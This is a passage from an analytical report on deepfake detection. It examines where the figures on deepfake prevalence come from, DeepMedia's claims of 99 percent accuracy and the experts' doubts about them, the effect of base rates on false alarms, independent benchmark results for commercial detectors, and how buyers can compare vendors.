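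A sixteenfold increase is also four doublings, or one every six months for two years. Deep Media claimed in its November 2023 slides that AI-generated content was growing "2x every 3-6 months". From 2023 to 2025, 500,000 becomes 8 million at the slower rate and 128 million at the faster one. *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025*, a report from another vendor, Proofly, also describes the increase as a doubling every six months.

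Someone may therefore have extended DeepMedia's forecast for 2023 at DeepMedia's own growth rate. If so, the 8 million contains no observations from 2024 or 2025, and the British government was repeating a forecast based on a small American company's figures. This is only a possible origin, because the slides' growth rate includes AI-written text and has no source, and two round numbers can easily differ by a factor of 16 by chance. DeepMedia's own figures for early 2023 also don't fit the slides' range well. If video deepfakes triple each year, they double about every seven and a half months, which is slower than the slides claim, while voice deepfakes, rising eightfold, double every four months.

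### Counts from defined samples

No system counts every deepfake on the internet, as Khalil acknowledges. The figures that can be checked come from narrower collections, and the problem can look far larger when measured in files rather than attacks. Resemble AI, Ahmed's company, reviewed 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026 and found 821 verified attacks involving 3.46 million synthetic files. One high-volume tool produced much of that output.

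Even one company's incident counts can be hard to reconcile. Khalil gives Resemble AI's total for 2025 as 1,567 unique incidents, while Bright Defense quotes the company as having verified 2,031 in the third quarter alone. A year's total cannot be smaller than the total for one of its quarters unless the two count different things. Resemble AI may have merged duplicates or tightened its definition for the annual figure.

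Entrust, which sells identity checks, found deepfakes in one in five attempts at biometric fraud among more than a billion verifications. Deepfakes made up a far smaller share of all the verifications, because most involved honest customers. The result is useful to a bank that wants to know what fraudsters are trying, but it cannot be used to estimate how common deepfakes are on the internet as a whole.

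AI-generated political content is easier to measure within a single election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) examines how prevalent AI-generated images were in that campaign and how they varied by partisanship and platform. It also sorts the images by intent into seven categories: defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated, hateful, benign and non-political. These categories separate an invented scandal about a candidate from harmless AI art, a distinction missing from the 500,000 and 8 million figures. They also come closer to what the senators needed to know in 2024, because the definition of deepfakes Gupta gave them excluded harmless images.

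## The 99 percent accuracy claim and the experts who questioned it, 2022 to 2026

Gupta gave the Senate no error rates, but by then the company had been publishing accuracy figures for almost two years. They ranged from 82 to 99 percent, depending on the date, the medium and the detector.

### The figures in order

In August 2022 Gupta told Tech Brew that the company's detectors were about 95 percent accurate on most kinds of synthetic faces, voices and aerial imagery. He said the company would not release them until they reached 99 percent, because the worst outcome would be a tool that labeled real media fake or fake media real.

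When DeepID launched a year later, the company claimed 99 percent for faces and voices and 95 percent for image manipulation, according to Tech Brew. The platform covered images from the start, so DeepMedia released that part of the product below its own standard. Text was further off. In the November 2023 slides, Deep Media gave these figures for its nine detectors:

| Medium | Overall | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
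|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Voices | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Text | 85% | 88% | 85% | 82% |

Only the best face detector and the best voice detector reached the 99 percent claimed at launch. For voices and text, the overall figure is the rounded average of the three detectors. The three face detectors average 96 percent, so the overall figure of 98 percent for faces must come from another calculation, perhaps a test of the combined system. If so, combining the face detectors did slightly worse than using the third one alone.

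In October 2024 Gupta gave a lower figure. Edwards quoted him as writing that "we regularly achieve more than 95% accuracy" on images, audio and video, and that such technology would never be 100 percent accurate. This figure is consistent with the 99 percent claim, and it may be lower because it includes images. But DeepMedia would have little reason to advertise 95 percent if it could show 99 percent.

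### What the company tested on

DeepMedia tested its face detectors on Celeb-DF, DeeperForensics and DFDC, which were also among its training sources. Tech Brew had described such datasets as the company's benchmarks in 2022, so DeepMedia apparently came to use the same collections for both training and testing.

The slides do not describe a separate test set, give its size or show how the company divided its clips. The company may well have kept the test clips apart from the training clips, since this is standard practice. But if frames from one video end up in both sets, a detector can score well by recognising the video rather than detecting a fake.

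Deep Media also tested its face detectors on faces from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide and on footage it had deliberately degraded. It concluded that face detection held up well, but said "ultra-low resolutions" needed more research. This is a limitation for checking social media, where platforms shrink and compress most uploads.

### The Washington Post investigation

The Washington Post published its investigation of DeepMedia and similar firms on 12 May 2024. According to a Tech Times summary, *Experts weigh AI deepfake detection software* (2024), the Post checked the LinkedIn profiles of DeepMedia's staff and found one machine learning engineer, who had finished an undergraduate degree in astrophysics two years earlier. Nobody on staff appeared to have a PhD or to be an AI specialist or forensic scientist.

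LinkedIn is an incomplete record, and the company described its team differently. According to its slides, Gupta had worked as a machine learning engineer for more than seven years, and Ofman had studied machine learning at Yale. A small team without doctorates can also build a good detector, because researchers publish many of the designs. Credentials matter more for testing, where mistakes that raise the score are easy to make and hard to notice.

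Wael Abd-Almageed, a Clemson University professor who specialises in deepfakes, objected to the lack of evidence, saying that Gupta could not simply tell other scientists "trust me". His objection holds even if the detector works as advertised.

Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, had spoken that month with four developers who claimed almost perfect detection. He said firms can reach such scores by training a model on one collection of deepfakes and then testing it on the same kind of fakes. Three of the four face datasets in DeepMedia's slides fit that description.

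Farid was also a competitor. His company, Get Real Labs (now GetReal), combines machine learning with reverse image searches and checks of shadows, geometry and compression settings, so he had a commercial reason to criticise firms that rely on machine learning alone. But he did not claim his own company had solved the problem, and said the science was not yet good enough to give clients a single "final answer". Later studies by other researchers also support his point about testing.

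Tech Times left out any reply DeepMedia may have given the Post. It put the company's military contracts at over $2 million, while Best of AI's summary of the same article says nearly $2 million, so neither retelling is reliable for fine detail.

### DeepMedia's best case

Later that month, Ofman described the product to Software Engineering Daily in more cautious terms than the 99 percent claim. He said DeepMedia reports significant, some, minimal or no signs of manipulation, and sets the thresholds for these levels using fakes from Instagram, Facebook and other social media. Heatmaps show the user which parts of an image influenced the result. Ofman considered it crucial to keep people involved in the decision, a view close to Farid's.

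He also said that within a week or two of a new generator's release, engineers make samples with it and check whether the existing detectors catch them before adding any to the training data. This check tests whether the detectors generalise, and a public log of the results would have been a strong answer to Farid.

Ofman said that fakes of prominent politicians may be easier to detect because their faces are in the training set. Columbia Journalism Review's *What journalists should know about deepfake detection technology in 2025* also mentions research suggesting that tools trained on particular people are promising. If so, a tool's good results on President Biden would be weak evidence that it could help the Air Force detect a fake of an officer with few videos online.

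The company published several test datasets that summer. Deep Media's *A New Era in Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (2024), released in June, offered more than 100,000 fake voice samples and argued that the industry was testing on fakes a year or two out of date. In August, Deep Media (2024) announced a set of 3,000 images, half of them AI-generated, that it had assembled with Purdue University, the University at Buffalo and the research institute SRI International.

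The company reported a ROC AUC of 0.96 on the images. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold for calling an item fake. Deep Media also claimed the "highest-ever achieved overall accuracy" but gave no percentage, and a record on a dataset that the company had only just released means little.

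The voice results in September were much more informative. DeepMedia (2024) reported 97 percent accuracy on more than 200,000 samples from 16 generators, with a false positive rate under 3 percent and a false negative rate of about 3.6 percent. Eight of the generators were absent from the training data, and the company said accuracy stayed above 95 percent on most generators, including these eight. If the figures are right, they are a direct answer to Farid's criticism, at least for voices.

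But the company scored its own detector, on audio that it had probably made itself. DeepMedia's *Our Mission* lists a voice dataset of the same size as a "laboratory" benchmark, which the company defines as samples it generated under "ideal" conditions, where noise and compression are easier to control. But on the dataset's page, *Unveiling The World's Largest Public Benchmark for High-Fidelity GenAI Voice Detection* (2024), the company calls its voice benchmark "In-The-Wild". To repeat the test, researchers would need approval to use the data and access to DeepMedia's detector.

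### What 99 percent means when fakes are rare

The false positives that can inflate a count of deepfakes also waste an analyst's time. Suppose an analyst screens 100,000 items, 100 of them fake, with a detector that is right 99 percent of the time on both real and fake items. The detector catches 99 fakes but also flags 999 real items, so only about 9 percent of its 1,098 alarms are correct. At 95 percent accuracy, it catches 95 fakes and flags 4,995 real items, so under 2 percent of its alarms are correct.

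The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is its false positive rate. The next table applies the formula to several base rates. The middle row uses DeepMedia's reported voice results, with the false positive rate set at 3 percent.

| Detector | 0.1% fake | 1% fake | 10% fake | 50% fake |
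|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right on both kinds | 9% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| DeepMedia's voice figures | 3% | 25% | 78% | 97% |
| 95% right on both kinds | 2% | 16% | 68% | 95% |

Half the images in DeepMedia's image dataset are fake, so results on it correspond to the last column. A bank that checks only suspicious calls might be somewhere in the middle. Monitoring all of social media is closer to the first column, and DeepMedia advertised that use in its slides, where it claimed to process "Millions of Videos Per Day".

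The detector could still be very useful. In the first example, it cuts 100,000 items to 1,098 and misses only one fake, which saves an analyst a lot of work. Gupta made this argument in October 2024 when he called the technology "a force multiplier for analysts". But someone has to check the flagged items. A platform that automatically labelled or removed every flagged video would mostly punish people who had posted real ones.

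### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found that detectors do much worse on fakes from the internet than on the datasets used to develop them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on this material compared with earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none of the commercial systems reached 90 percent accuracy. It is unclear whether DeepMedia's system was among them.

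In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes on social media. Ten professional annotators labelled each item, and experts on political deepfakes rechecked the uncertain ones. In September 2025 the Purdue researchers ran nine commercial tools on the images and three on the videos. DeepMedia's tool was not among them, although the company had named Purdue as a partner a year earlier.

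On images, accuracy ranged from 49 percent to Reality Defender's 94 percent. On videos, the best tool reached 77 percent and Hive's reached 45 percent, missing about two-thirds of the fakes. The paper once describes that two-thirds rate as real videos labelled fake, but the results for a model that labels everything fake show that it counts missed fakes. Most items were fake, so labelling everything fake would have scored 86 percent on the images and 82 percent on the videos. Four tools beat that baseline on images, and none did on videos.

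The researchers noted that several companies claim more than 98 or 99 percent accuracy, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65 percent. Three government-funded detectors, developed under DARPA's SemaFor programme, missed more than 80 percent of the fake images, probably because they were built for older generators.

The test counted memes and ordinary Photoshop edits as "fake", which put the tools at a disadvantage because an AI detector may not be designed to catch them. It also included few real images. Reality Defender's published percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about four of 32 real images, a sample too small to estimate its false positive rate with any precision.

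Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, built a smaller and deliberately difficult test of 79 fake and 21 real images, most of them no more than 256 pixels on the long side. They ran five commercial services, again without DeepMedia:

| Service | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 85% | 84% | 2 of 21 |
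| TruthScan | 49% | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 45% | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 41% | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Hive had scored 84 percent on the political images a year earlier. Its AUC on the new images was still 0.90, so it ranked fakes above real images fairly well, but the standard threshold of 0.5 was too high for them. Accuracy depends on the detector, the test images and the threshold, so DeepMedia's 99 percent figure means little without a description of the test.

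The service with the highest accuracy may not be the best for screening social media either. Neural Defend wrongly flagged a seventh of the real images, a rate that would give an analyst too many false alarms to handle. TruthScan flagged none, but with only 21 real images, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 13 percent. Deshmukh and colleagues call the collection a stress test and do not present the scores as estimates of accuracy in normal use.

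One earlier trial may have included DeepMedia's software. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes tests of public detectors in February 2024, in which a deepfake of Barack Obama passed as genuine after the testers lowered its resolution and cut off the end. RNA News' repost of the article, *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, lists a tool called DeepID, which may be DeepMedia's platform. The trial was a small hands-on exercise and did not measure accuracy.

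### How buyers can compare vendors

DeepMedia was one of about 40 detection startups by June 2024, according to Marketplace. Many of them advertised a single accuracy figure. Resemble AI's 98 percent and DeepMedia's 99 percent are both hard to interpret without knowing how they were tested. Reality Defender, which reports probabilities, has an advantage because outside researchers have published results for its product at least twice. Those results differ by almost nine percentage points, but a buyer can see why from the published research.

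The nonprofit TrueMedia offered a free deepfake detector that combined its own models with those of partner companies. TrueMedia's head, Oren Etzioni, put the tool's accuracy at about 90 percent in April 2024, according to GeekWire's *With elections looming, TrueMedia releases AI deepfake detector for journalists and fact-checkers*. TrueMedia announced in January 2025 that it was closing and released the tool's code later that month, according to its page *In the media*. Anyone can now inspect and test the code, but without maintenance it will probably become as outdated as the SemaFor detectors.

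Products also differ in what they examine. Biometric Update's *Deepfake Detection Market Report Buyers Guide* (2025) covers tools that analyse content such as faces and voices, and tools that look for signs of spoofing in metadata or signals from the user's device. A bank can use device signals to protect a video call, but they don't help an intelligence analyst with a clip downloaded from Telegram. General-purpose AI models are another option. In the Purdue test, GPT-5 had a higher AUC on images than any of the nine commercial detectors, though it was less accurate than the best of them.

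Shared benchmarks make detectors easier to compare. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. Microsoft lists an update in spring 2026 and allows the data to be used for evaluation but not for training or commercial purposes, which may limit its use in purchasing decisions. DARPA's AI FORCE challenges are a public competition. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses*, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL, now runs them and announces the results.

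A buyer cannot choose a detector on the basis of a public benchmark alone, because vendors can tune their products to it and attackers can change their methods. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing against attackers who deliberately alter fakes to escape detection, and treats the choice of threshold as part of the evaluation. Both are essential for a military buyer worried about Russia and China.

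The most useful test is therefore a trial on the buyer's own material, with a fixed threshold and files the vendor has never seen. The trial needs many more real items than the published tests contain. To be 95 percent confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 1 percent, a buyer would have to run about 300 real items without a false alarm. For a rate below 0.1 percent, which social media screening requires, the buyer would need about 3,000.
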